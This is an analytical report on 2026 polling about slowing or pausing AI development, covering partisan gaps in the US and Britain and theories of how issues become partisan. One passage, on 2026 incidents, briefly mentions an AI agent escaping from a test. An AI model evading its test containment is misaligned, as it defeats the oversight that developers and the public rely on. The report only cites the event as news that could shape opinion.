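Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and to competing with countries like China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm, the Los Angeles Times reported. This may explain the gap on pace. Republicans want humans to stay in control about as much as Democrats do, but more of them also value growth and competitiveness, which a slower pace might hurt. A 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque interviewed for the story worried that people would overuse AI and lose personal connections, but said that its speed "doesn't really bother me".

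Neither party had much of an advantage on AI. Of all adults, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, 39% trusted neither and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped. Adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI by 67% to 31%.

The July and September polls are too different to show that the gap on pace nearly doubled between those months. YouGov surveyed adult citizens from a panel of volunteers, while AP-NORC surveyed all adults, using a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. YouGov asked whether AI was "advancing" too quickly, while AP-NORC asked how fast it was developing in the United States, which could bring the country's government to mind. The two surveys that began on 17 February found gaps 18 points apart, though opinion had no time to change, so a 10-point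 difference between differently worded questions is not surprising.

Sampling error alone could account for most of the change in the gap. The margin of error on the July gap is about 8 points. If Democrats and Republicans each made up a third of AP-NORC's sample, the margin on the September gap is 6.6 points. The margin on the change is therefore √(8² + 6.6²), or a little over 10 points, which is about the size of the change.

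The share of undecided people also affects which party seems to have moved. In the published figures, the share saying AI was advancing too quickly rose by 8 points among Democrats and fell by 2 among Republicans. But YouGov's three answers add up to only 89%, whereas AP-NORC's add up to about 99%. If undecided people were equally common in both parties in July, then among those who gave an opinion, 76% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In that case Democrats did not move at all, and Republicans fell by 9 points. The assumption may well be wrong, but the published figures do not show whether Democrats became more worried over the summer or Republicans less so. To find out, YouGov or AP-NORC would have to repeat its own question.

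### Why the parties changed places

Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats while Joe Biden was president, but this was no longer true five months after Trump returned to office in January 2025. People may worry less about a new technology when their own party oversees it. If that explains the change, the gap should have held steady until the 2024 election or the inauguration, and then the parties should have moved quickly in opposite directions.

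The evidence mostly fits a change of president as the explanation. The two parties moved in opposite directions between 2023 and 2025, and Pew's 2025 analysis describes Republicans as the more concerned party "since 2021", which implies that they still were in August 2024. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that the parties also changed places on confidence in the government to regulate AI between 2024 and February 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reports from the Axios Harris poll of company reputations that the parties' opinions of AI companies were roughly the same in 2024 and had moved far apart by 2026, and it connects the change to the new administration's enthusiasm for AI. But a change of president would not explain further widening during 2026, since Trump was in office throughout. This explanation also implies that Republicans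 would become the more concerned party again under a Democratic president, which nobody can check yet.

A related explanation is that Trump's statements changed opinion. If so, Republican opinion should have shifted after he spoke, and Democratic opinion should have moved less, unless Democrats were reacting against him. In September 2026 he rejected a slowdown, but this was more than a year after Pew found the parties level, so it cannot have caused the reversal. His administration's earlier support for AI might have contributed, but polls cannot easily separate the effect of what a president says from the effect of his being president. The September rejection may have moved some Republicans, but the published Republican figure fell by only 2 points, so whether the polls show a shift depends on how undecided people are treated.

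Republicans might also have grown less concerned for reasons unrelated to politics, such as getting used to AI. Their concern should then have declined gradually from 2023, whoever won the election. Pew's party figures for 2023 and 2025 fit either a gradual or a sudden decline. But familiarity should have reduced Democrats' concern too, since the two parties used chatbots about equally in February 2026 (49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats). Fox's figures also imply a small rise in Republican worry, which is further evidence against the familiarity explanation.

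Another possibility is that people came to associate "artificial intelligence" with a different technology. Pew's 2021 survey also covered the algorithms that social media companies use to find false information, and Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to see them as a means of censorship. By 2026, people most often associated the term with chatbots. If this change had caused the reversal, the gap should have narrowed soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but it was still 13 points in the summer of 2023.

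The incidents of 2026 came too late to explain why Democrats caught up with Republicans. The incidents Pointer lists are the Hugging Face attack, other breaches of company and government websites, and OpenAI's decision in September to cancel the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. By then Democrats had been level with Republicans on Pew's question for a year and ahead on several others. The incidents could still have widened the gap, and if they did, Democratic concern should have jumped after July. The YouGov poll is a poor baseline because the Hugging Face attack was already in the news when the poll was taken. The share of all adults who thought AI was moving too fast was 63% in both February and July and 64% in September, so any jump among Democrats must have been small or offset by a fall among others.

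An AI agent escaping from a test is not an obviously partisan event, so a reaction limited to Democrats would need explaining. Democrats may have been paying more attention. In February, 53% of them had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 45% of Republicans. They also had less confidence that the government would deal with the problem, which may have made the news more alarming to them.

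## British opinion by party and political values

In September 2026, two polls asked the British public about pausing AI development. Neither poll's published report gives results by party, so the gap between, say, Labour and Reform UK voters remains unknown. The evidence about party comes from questions on related policies, such as a tax on AI, and from a survey that sorted people by their political values.

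### Support for a pause in September 2026

POLITICO's September poll covered the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. In Britain, 51% thought AI was already good enough and its development should pause, the highest share in the six countries, compared with 48% in the United States. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the poll, puts support in the six countries between 45.1% and 50.8%, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The margin on a difference between two countries is about 3 points, so Britain's lead over the United States could be due to chance.

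Britons may be no more supportive of a pause than Americans. In each country, between 30.6% and 39.8% of people wanted AI development to continue. Among those who chose a side, between 56% and 62% of Britons chose a pause, depending on where Britain fell in that range, compared with 61% of Americans.

IrtaFax reports POLITICO's observation that caution about rapid development was common among supporters of different parties, especially in Europe and Canada, and that political differences were more noticeable in the United States. This suggests that the party gap in Britain is smaller than the 14 points between Harris and Trump voters. But the observation is about caution in several countries at once, and it is as consistent with a British gap of 10 points as with one of 2.

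Opinium asked UK adults a different question for the radio station LBC. According to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, 37% wanted a pause in developing the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards are in place, and another 18% wanted development to stop altogether. In total, 55% wanted at least a pause, close to POLITICO's 51%. POLITICO's poll didn't offer a complete stop as an answer, so people who wanted one presumably chose the pause. In the Opinium poll, 69% wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less, so at least 14% of adults wanted more regulation but neither a pause nor a stop.

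Britons were growing more worried about the impact of AI, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September after a week of warnings about the technology's risks. In October, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI companies. Yet half of Britons use AI every week, and their main concerns about it are privacy and trust, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. In an earlier YouGov poll of 1,287 adults, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

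### Has opinion changed, or the question?

In 2024 Public First asked Britons about a list of AI policies, and a ban on new AI research was the only one that more people thought bad than good. In 2026 it found that half of Britons supported a pause. The two questions differ too much to show whether opinion changed. The 2024 question was about a ban on new research in general, while the 2026 question described a pause and gave a reason for it.

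Opinium's 18% is a better comparison with the 2024 result because both figures measure support for a complete stop. That was a minority view even after weeks of public warnings. Some of the 37% who chose a pause might also have called a ban a good idea if asked about it separately, so support for a ban could be higher than 18%. Still, the two polls are consistent with no large change in opinion since 2024.

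Repeated poll questions show a modest shift towards pessimism about AI. Researchers at King's College London and Responsible AI UK, a research programme, found that 48% of UK adults saw more risks than benefits in AI in October 2023 and 52% did in June 2026. The share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%, according to To Thema Online's *4 στους 10 γυρίζουν την πλάτη στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of their report, so the gap widened from 10 points to 18. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) is based on the same report.

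Public demand for AI regulation rose faster, at least at first. *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts et al., 2025) reports that 72% of the public would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, up from 62% in a survey first run in November 2022.

Comparing answers to different questions makes the change look much larger. In July 2024, 39% of British adults expected AI to make society better and 31% expected it to make society worse, according to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024). In April 2026, in an Opinium survey for King's College London, 24% thought AI was positive for humanity and 39% disagreed. Optimists appear to have gone from 8 points ahead to 15 behind, a swing of 23 points in under two years. Answers to the repeated question moved by only 8 points over a longer period, so much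 of the larger swing probably comes from asking about "humanity" rather than society, and about AI's value rather than its expected effects.

The same problem affects questions about speed. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, a report on British attitudes to AI, cites Ada Lovelace Institute polling from September 2025 in which 89% wanted safety to take priority over speed, even if that meant slowing development. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports an Opinium poll from seven months later in which two-thirds said AI companies should be closely regulated, even if that slows development. Worry was rising over that period, so the gap of more than 20 points is better explained by the wording than by a fall in support for caution, because "safety" is easier to agree with than "closely regulated". Neither question asked people whether they supported a pause.

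### Party figures on other AI questions

In May 2026, YouGov asked about a tax on work done by AI and published the results by how people had voted in 2024. Diffusion mostly grouped people by voting intention in its survey of 2,911 UK adults. YouGov carried out that survey in December 2025, with extra interviews among some ethnic minorities and in marginal seats.

| Question | People grouped by | Labour | Conservative | Reform UK | Liberal Democrat | Green |
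|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support a tax on AI (YouGov) | 2024 vote | 55–58% | 38% | 34% | 55–58% | 55–58% |
| Rein in billionaires' power, in preference to supporting business (Diffusion) | Voting intention | 62% | 47% | 55% | Not reported | 90% |
| Very or extremely important that the UK develops its own AI (Diffusion) | Voting intention | 65% | 56% | 53% | Not reported | 37% |
| Share anonymised NHS data with researchers and companies, support minus opposition (Diffusion) | Voting intention | +14 | Not reported | −8 | Not reported | −19 |
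| A pause in AI development | – | None published | None published | None published | None published | None published |

The gap between Labour and Reform voters on the AI tax is at least 21 points, wider than the American gap on a pause. Reform voters were almost evenly divided, with 34% in favour and 31% against, and Conservatives supported the tax by 38% to 27%, so the parties were not on opposite sides. The gap is also weak evidence about a pause, because left and right disagree about many taxes and some of the difference probably has nothing to do with AI.

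Diffusion's question about billionaires has a similar weakness. Respondents chose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth. Diffusion describes the first option as the only framing it tested that bridges the divide between Greens and Reform. Most supporters of both parties chose it, but their shares differed by 35 points. Neither option mentioned AI, so someone who wants to rein in billionaires could still want faster AI development.

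When asked about a British AI industry, Labour and Green supporters were furthest apart, although both parties are on the left. On NHS data, Labour supporters were on one side and Green and Reform supporters on the other. A left-right scale predicts neither result. Supporters of the governing party seem more willing to trust new uses of technology than supporters of its challengers on either the left or the right.

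In the Diffusion survey, the question closest to a pause was about who should oversee leading AI companies. Overall, 78% wanted the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems, and 10% preferred to trust the companies to manage safety voluntarily. Respondents could support such powers without wanting a pause now. Separately, 65% thought AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly. Diffusion publishes neither result by party.

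Diffusion also played respondents five short campaign messages while they rated them from 0 to 100. The message closest to the usual case for a pause warned of runaway risks and urged people to build safeguards now. It finished at 66.1, the lowest of the five, while a message about an independent regulator with the power to switch off unsafe systems finished at 72.2. The ratings predate the warnings of September 2026, which may have made runaway risks seem less remote. The report gives scores by party only for a message about innovation and growth, which Conservative voters rated at 71.5, Labour voters at 69.1 and Green voters at 59.3.

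### Political values in the British Social Attitudes survey

The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) publishes the long-running British Social Attitudes series. The chapter on AI in the 42nd report, by Sippy and colleagues, measures political values in detail but has no figures by party.

The survey used NatCen's panel, with extra interviews with people on low incomes, people with little access to digital technology and ethnic minorities. Panel members had already answered two sets of agree-or-disagree statements that NatCen uses to score values. One set places people on a left-right scale based on economic questions, such as redistribution, and the other places them on a libertarian-authoritarian scale based on questions of social order, such as punishment and obedience. Sippy and colleagues compared the third of respondents at one end of each scale with the third at the other,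 about 1,080 people in each group.

"Libertarian" here means socially liberal, not opposed to taxes and government, which is often its meaning in American politics. Sippy and colleagues sometimes mix the two meanings, as when they suggest that libertarians may welcome AI because it increases market competition. Their results do not fit the American meaning, since libertarians were more likely than authoritarians to want AI regulated.

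Respondents rated how beneficial and how worrying they found eight uses of AI. Subtracting concern from benefit gives a net score between −3 and +3, where a positive score means benefits outweigh concerns.

| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk from scans | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
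| Large language models, such as ChatGPT | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Assessing loan repayment risk | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Deciding welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Political values affect opinion most when AI helps the state police people or decide who gets benefits. People on the right and authoritarians were much more positive about both uses. On large language models, which are central to the argument over a pause, left and right differed by 0.1 points on a scale spanning six points.

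The differences mostly remained when the researchers used regression, a statistical method, to compare people of similar age, income, education, ethnicity and digital skills. More right-wing people were still more positive about every use except driverless cars. But political values were little help in predicting what someone thought of most uses of AI. Together with all those other traits, they explained only 16% of the variation in views of facial recognition and 1% for mental health chatbots.

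Left and right also differed in their worries. Job losses from robots that care for patients worried 62% of the left-wing group and 44% of the right-wing group. Discrimination by AI that decides who is eligible for welfare worried 23% of the left-wing group and 8% of the right-wing group. These differences could open a partisan gap if the debate over AI moved towards jobs and fairness.

On regulation, the groups were close. Respondents chose from a list of things that would make them more comfortable with AI:

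- Laws and regulations appealed to 76% of the left-wing group and 70% of the right-wing group, and to 77% of libertarians and 67% of authoritarians.
- Approval by a government regulator appealed to 58% and 55%, and to 58% and 54%.

Sippy and colleagues conclude that income and digital skills predict these answers better than values do. Their comparison slightly understates the effect of values, because the figure for digital skills compares people who have them with people who do not, while the figure for values gives the effect of a single point on a longer scale. The 10-point difference between libertarians and authoritarians on laws is small, but it is the clearest sign in the chapter of a political divide over regulation.

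The results allow a rough guess about differences between parties. Green voters tend to be left-wing and libertarian, while Reform voters tend to be authoritarian and further right. If the differences on the two scales added up, Green and Reform voters at opposite extremes of both scales would be about 16 points apart in their support for laws, with large majorities of each in favour. Most voters are less extreme, so the real gap is probably smaller.

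This guess does not extend to a pause, because the chapter covers only uses of AI and what would make people comfortable with them. It has no questions about the pace of development or limits on more powerful systems. People who want a law before the police use facial recognition may not object to a company training a larger model. The chapter also appeared in July 2025, more than a year before the incidents and warnings of 2026.

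### Voters leaving Labour

Diffusion links Labour's losses since the 2024 election partly to AI. It says people leaving the party are "markedly more concerned" about AI than those staying, see more risks, feel less protected and more often think the technology is moving too fast. The report gives no percentages for either group alongside this claim, so readers cannot tell how large the difference is.

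Diffusion says that philanthropic funding paid for its *UK AI Compass Report* and that no funder influenced the findings. The report's stated aim is to help whoever governs build a majority, not to brief one party against another. Even so, much of it is campaign advice for people who want stronger AI regulation, including advice on how Labour could win back voters, so Diffusion has an interest in showing that AI affects how people vote.

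A third of respondents had voted Labour in 2024, and only about 44% of them would do so again. But AI is unlikely to be why most of the rest left. When Diffusion asked which issues mattered most, 29% named the cost of living and 23% immigration, while AI was in the low single digits. The report says that worry about AI is not the only cause of Labour's losses, though its summary still says that "AI anxiety is reshaping the electoral map".

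The leavers may also be more worried because of their demographics. Labour's support fell by 21 points among women and 12 among men, and women were 10 points more likely than men to be concerned about AI. Ethnic minority voters have stayed with Labour more than white voters have, and they are also more excited about AI, by 30% to 17%. These shifts would leave Labour with less worried supporters even if AI changed nobody's vote. Comparing leavers and stayers of the same sex, age and ethnicity would show how much of the gap these traits explain, but Diffusion does not report such a comparison.

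Among all adults, 80% doubted the government's ability to control AI. Diffusion argues that distrust divides worried voters, with those who have given up on the state going to Reform and those who still think it can act going to the Greens. Several of its figures contradict this argument. It sorted people into six groups by their attitudes to AI. In the group it treats as the clearest example of the more trusting, Green-bound voter, only 10% trusted the government on AI, compared with 18% of the public. In the least trusting group, where 3% did, slightly more people intended to vote Green (28%) than Reform (25%).

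The regional evidence is no stronger. Diffusion lists four regions to show that Reform gained most where distrust was highest. London had the least distrust and the smallest Reform gain of the four. Among the other three, however, gains were larger where distrust was lower. Scotland had the lowest distrust of the three and the largest gain, at 21 points, while the East Midlands had the highest distrust and the smallest gain, at 11 points.

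General distrust still explains the main claim better than a party difference over AI does. People who still supported Labour in December 2025 were backing the governing party, so they had more reason than most to believe that the government would handle AI well. Republicans in the United States also became less concerned about AI once their own party held the presidency. A similar effect in Britain would create a gap between Labour supporters and everyone else, including both Green and Reform supporters. Such a gap would be weak evidence of whether left and right disagree over a pause. It might also have changed since the survey, as Andy Burnham has replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister.

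### Finding a split among five parties

Even a good British poll can miss a real gap between parties because its sample is split among so many of them. In Diffusion's survey, 23% of adults intended to vote Reform, 16% Green, 14% Labour and 10% Conservative. A poll of 2,000 people with the same shares would include about 460 Reform supporters, 320 Greens, 280 Labour supporters and 200 Conservatives. Before weighting, the gap between Labour and Reform supporters would have a margin of error of about 7 points, and the gap between Conservatives and Greens about 9. Such a poll would detect a gap as wide as the American one but would probably miss one of 5 or 6 points.

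YouGov used a larger sample in February 2026, when it asked 4,668 adults in Great Britain a single question about AI development. With the same party shares, a sample of that size would reduce the margin of error on the Labour–Reform gap to about 5 points.

Comparing all ten pairs of parties also produces false gaps. If five equally sized groups held identical opinions, an analyst who tested every pair at the 95% level would still find at least one "significant" gap in about 29% of polls. The simplest correction is to require stronger evidence for each pair by replacing the 1.96 in the margin-of-error formula with 2.81. This raises the margin of error for the gap between the Conservatives and the Greens from about 9 points to nearly 13.

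Party groups become even smaller when an experiment splits the sample. Diffusion asked a third of its respondents a neutral question about whether the UK should develop its own AI. Another third got a version about relying on the United States, and the rest got one about China getting there first. Among people who voted Green in 2024, support for British AI was 39% with the neutral question and 59% with the United States version, which Diffusion calls the largest framing effect in its data. Those voters made up 6% of the sample, or about 55 people per version. The margin of error on the 20-point difference is about 18 points before weighting and roughly 27 points after it, because Diffusion's weighting widens its margins by about 45%. The difference could therefore be due to chance.

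A partisan split is harder to establish than a gap, because the pollster has to show that most supporters of one party favour a pause and most supporters of the other oppose it. In a sample of 200 Conservatives, at least 57% would have to oppose a pause before an analyst could be confident that most Conservatives do. If 15% were undecided, at most 28% could be in favour.

Labour's figure can also depend heavily on whether a pollster uses past vote or voting intention. Suppose that about half of Labour's 2024 voters have since left the party, and that 65% of those who left favour a pause, compared with 50% of those who stayed. Support among Labour voters would then be about 58% if the pollster used 2024 vote and about 50% if it used voting intention.

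## How new issues become partisan

Supporters of rival parties may come to disagree about a new issue because their leaders have taken sides, or because it involves values they already disagreed about. If voters follow leaders, a modest gap in support for an AI pause could become a large one soon after the parties take opposite positions. If voters instead reason from their own values, leaders' statements should matter less, and the gaps in current polls are a better guide to future opinion.

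### From leaders to voters

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) is the best-known account of how voters follow leaders. Zaller argued that most people have no fixed opinion on most policies. They carry around a mixture of arguments that reached them through the news, mainly from politicians and experts, and they answer a pollster with whichever ones come to mind. For a message to change someone's answer, that person has to receive it and then accept it:

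chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

People who follow politics closely receive more political messages. They are also better at recognising party cues, which are signals of where their side stands, so they reject more messages from the other side.

Suppose a leading Democrat calls for an AI pause, and 80% of attentive people hear about it but only 20% of inattentive people do. Half of the Democrats who hear the call accept it. Among Republicans who hear it, 5% of the attentive accept it, compared with 30% of the inattentive, who may not notice that a Democrat made it. As a result, 40% of all attentive Democrats and 4% of all attentive Republicans accept the call, a gap of 36 percentage points. Among inattentive people, 10% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans accept it, a gap of 4 points.

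When party leaders disagree on an issue, the partisan gap should be widest among people who follow politics closely. If leaders agree, those people should move towards the shared position, whichever party they support. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. Pollsters could look for them on AI by comparing the partisan gap among people who follow politics closely with the gap among everyone else.

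The model may also explain why the partisan gap on AI has been fairly small. Many prominent calls for a pause or slowdown since 2023 have come from researchers, campaigners and company executives. Those calls gave voters no party cue to reject, so supporters of both parties could accept them at similar rates.

A party's supporters need to learn its position through news coverage, and it is unclear whether American media have conveyed the parties' positions on AI. *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”* (2026) links greater use of liberal mass media to more positive opinions of AI. If liberal outlets were teaching Democrats to distrust AI, greater use would more likely be linked to negative opinions. This is only a correlation, though, and people choose their own news, so the coverage may not have caused the opinions.

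Edward Carmines and James Stimson described the slower part of the process in *Issue Evolution* (1989), a study of how race came to divide the American parties. Politicians first took clearly different positions, and voters noticed and began to like or dislike the parties partly for that reason. Eventually party loyalty and opinion on race came to match, because some people changed their views, others changed party, and new voters joined the party that suited them. Once an issue reaches that stage, the party's position is part of what it means to support the party, and a leader who wants to abandon it risks looking disloyal.

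Most new issues never become partisan. In September 2026, American voters had barely begun to see a difference between the parties on AI. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

### What makes politicians divide

Neither book explains why politicians would divide over AI in particular. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied AI laws in American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022 and proposed four triggers:

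- **Competing problem definitions.** Politicians can disagree about what a law is for. An algorithm that nobody can inspect is a new problem without a party history, whereas racial discrimination has a long one.
- **Preferred policy tools.** A duty to notify people is a soft tool. Formal government regulation is a hard one, and it revives old arguments about the size of government.
- **Stakeholder participation.** Legislators notice who speaks for and against a bill. Industry lobbyists facing civil rights groups is a familiar partisan contest.
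- **Placement among policy subsystems.** A subsystem is the established network of officials and interest groups around a subject such as policing or insurance. AI fits several, so a bill's supporters can pick the one with the least party conflict, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping".

A survey emailed to 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021 drew responses from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Of those who replied, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately. Social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76% of the Democrats and 70% of the Republicans. But 67% of the Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of the Republicans. Most of the Republicans wanted looser oversight or self-regulation by industry.

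The partisan gap also varied with how AI was used. For policing, 51% of Democratic and 18% of Republican respondents thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The figures were 65% and 29% for autonomous weapons, and 28% and 31% for self-driving vehicles.

With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, the gap between the parties has a margin of error of about 18 points when support is near 50%. The gaps over formal regulation, policing and weapons are larger than this margin. The apparent agreements are much weaker evidence, since a true gap of 15 points would go undetected more often than not. Legislators who answer a survey about AI may also be unusually interested in the subject.

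A bill can gain or lose a party's support as its provisions and the arguments for it change. In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered a bill on the algorithms that help courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the tools might be racially biased, and the bill required proof that they weren't. Opponents disputed that there was any such bias. The Republican sponsor then removed the requirement and focused on transparency, keeping public access to the information behind the tools. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. The bill also had help from the bail insurance industry, which loses business when courts release defendants. The industry wanted the algorithms regulated and took part in drafting the bill.

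In Illinois, support for rules on AI in hiring became more partisan as the rules grew stronger. In 2019, members of both parties voted for a law that required companies to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. An amendment two years later covered companies that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person, and required them to report applicants' race and ethnicity. A small bloc of Republicans voted against it, although it had no enforcement provisions.

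Colorado's legislature passed two laws a year apart by very different votes. The first, in 2021, required insurers to test and report on their pricing algorithms because of concerns about discrimination. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or sought major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines.

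The 2022 law temporarily stopped police and public schools from acquiring facial recognition systems. All six academics who gave evidence supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for this one, even though it was much stricter. The law paused buying AI, not developing it, but it shows that Republican legislators will sometimes accept a temporary halt.

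These cases can't establish which trigger matters most, because several changed at once. The second Colorado bill differed from the first in the problem, the tool, the witnesses and the subject. Jacobson and colleagues also looked only at bills that became law, which excludes any that party conflict blocked.

The triggers give mixed predictions about whether a pause on advanced AI would become partisan. Losing control of an AI system is a new problem, which should make cooperation easier, but a compulsory halt is among the strictest measures a government can impose, which should make it harder. Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on soft measures may be a "pseudo-consensus" that breaks down when legislators consider stronger ones. Voters showed a similar pattern in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll. Those from different parties almost agreed that companies should first prove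 they can control smarter-than-human AI, but they differed widely when the choice was between a legal halt and no regulation.

### Voters' own values and beliefs

The rival explanation is that parties follow their voters. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs treated parties as competitors that choose policies to win votes. On this view, a party would oppose a pause because its voters already did, perhaps out of distrust of government. Its leaders' statements would reflect a split that already existed among voters.

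Experiments on other issues support both explanations. In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen gave students either a generous or a strict welfare proposal. Those who learned which party backed it followed the party and almost ignored the content. John Bullock, in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), gave people much more detail about a policy and found that the content influenced them at least as much as the party's position. A party's position therefore seems to matter most when people know little else about a proposal, and most voters probably know little about an AI pause.

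Some beliefs about AI had already lined up with party by late 2023. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) analysed a YouGov survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians from that November. The survey asked about AI's economic effects, such as whether AI would replace workers or complement their skills. The paper used latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people with similar patterns of answers.

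*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro 2026) describes four groups: Complementers, who expect AI to help workers; Substituters, who expect it to replace them; Skeptics, who doubt that it will have the promised effects; and Uncertains. People who believed AI was a threat tended to prefer policies that delay job loss to policies that help workers adapt. This belief also divided voters along existing party lines.

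Substituters were more likely to want taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and restrictions on immigration. No American party offers all three. Republicans favour tighter immigration, while Democrats are usually more willing to tax and regulate companies. Either party could therefore try to win these voters, whose beliefs alone do not determine which party would end up favouring limits on AI.

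A single survey cannot show whether people's beliefs led them to a party or the party led them to the beliefs. Few politicians were campaigning on AI in 2023, but that does not prove that voters formed their views first. Dolan (2026) writes in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that voters tend to adopt their leaders' view, which the survey cannot establish either.

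*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and finds that the two groups differ systematically in how they expect AI to affect firms, consumers and workers. This is slight evidence against the idea that parties simply reflect their voters, though local politicians in Canada may be a poor guide to party leaders in Washington or London.

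The values explanation fits less well with Pew's surveys, in which Republicans stopped being the more concerned party within two years. People's basic values rarely change that fast, so values could explain the change only if AI had come to involve different values than before.

### The party in power

The change of president is another possible explanation. *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2024, last updated June 2026) provides better evidence of timing than Pew's occasional surveys. Since 18 April 2024, Jones has used an automated system to ask 11 Americans a day how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered.

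Average Republican support rose above average Democratic support in December 2024, between Trump's election and his inauguration, and stayed higher. Jones suggests, as a hypothesis for further study, that people support powerful new technologies more when their own party holds power. The timing is consistent with this, but also with party cues, because the election gave Trump's allies more influence over what Republicans heard about AI.

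The exact month is uncertain because the survey had only about eleven respondents a day, or 330 a month. If 120 of them came from each party and answers on the seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.7, the margin of error on the gap between the parties in any one month would be about 0.4 points. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and only about 5% of them were 65 or over.

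A change of president cannot explain the overall trend. If holding power were the only influence, gains in support in the winning party should roughly have offset losses in the other. Instead, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30, on a scale from −3 to +3. Jones estimates that support rose until about April 2025 and then fell by nearly a full point a year.

### An experiment on deceptive campaigning

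Surveys alone cannot separate these explanations. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different things, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from what they read. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, used this method to test whether news of parties misusing AI affects support for a moratorium. They asked whether "the development, training, and use of powerful AI systems" should stop immediately and be forbidden for the time being, a broader measure than most pause proposals.

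The first experiment, in June 2024, divided 1,985 Americans into four groups of nearly 500. One group read that candidates from all parties were using AI to make fake videos of opponents behaving badly. Two others read about AI that tailored messages to voters or saved campaign staff time, and the fourth read nothing. Support for the moratorium was 38% among those who read about the fake videos and 29% among those who read nothing. It was about 31% and 32% in the other two groups, so reading about AI in politics had little effect unless the AI was used to deceive.

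The second experiment, later that month, added information about parties. In samples of nearly 1,500 Democrats, Republicans and independents, some people read that Democratic candidates were making such videos, some read that Republican candidates were, and the rest read nothing.

| Respondents | Support for a moratorium with no information | Change when Republicans were blamed (95% interval) | Change when Democrats were blamed (95% interval) |
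|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 28% | +12 points (6 to 18) | +7 points (1 to 12) |
| Independents | about 34% | +4 points (−1 to 10) | +3 points (−3 to 9) |
| Republicans | 39% | 0 points (−6 to 6) | +5 points (−1 to 11) |

Among participants given no information, Republicans were 11 points more likely than Democrats to support a moratorium. The samples did not represent all party supporters, but the gap is consistent with Pew's finding that Republicans were more concerned than Democrats while Biden was president. Reading about Republican deception raised Democratic support to about 40% and left Republican support unchanged, which closed the gap.

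Both parties' supporters reacted about 5 points more strongly when the other side was to blame. A difference that size could easily be due to chance within either party alone. Pooling the two samples gives a margin of error of a little over 4 points, so the pattern is probably real, but rounding in the published figures makes even this uncertain.

Another question, which asked whether AI regulation should focus on safety (1) or innovation (7), gave a stronger sign of partisan reasoning. Reading a paragraph about Republican deception pushed the parties apart, moving Democrats 0.28 points towards safety and Republicans 0.27 points towards innovation. The paper's summary table lists the Republican result as support for the prediction that people would give safety more priority, but a move towards 7 means they gave it less.

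Jungherr and colleagues told respondents which party was behind the deception but not where either party stood on halting AI. The experiment therefore shows how people react to misconduct and does not test whether they would follow their leaders on a pause. It also measured opinion immediately after respondents read a short text, and the effect may have faded within days. All the respondents were American, so the results are weak evidence about opinion in Britain.

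### Testing party cues on a pause

To test party cues directly, researchers would keep the description of a pause the same and change only who supports or opposes it. A framing experiment changes the argument instead. In one with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) described the environmental effects of AI as either positive or negative (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*).

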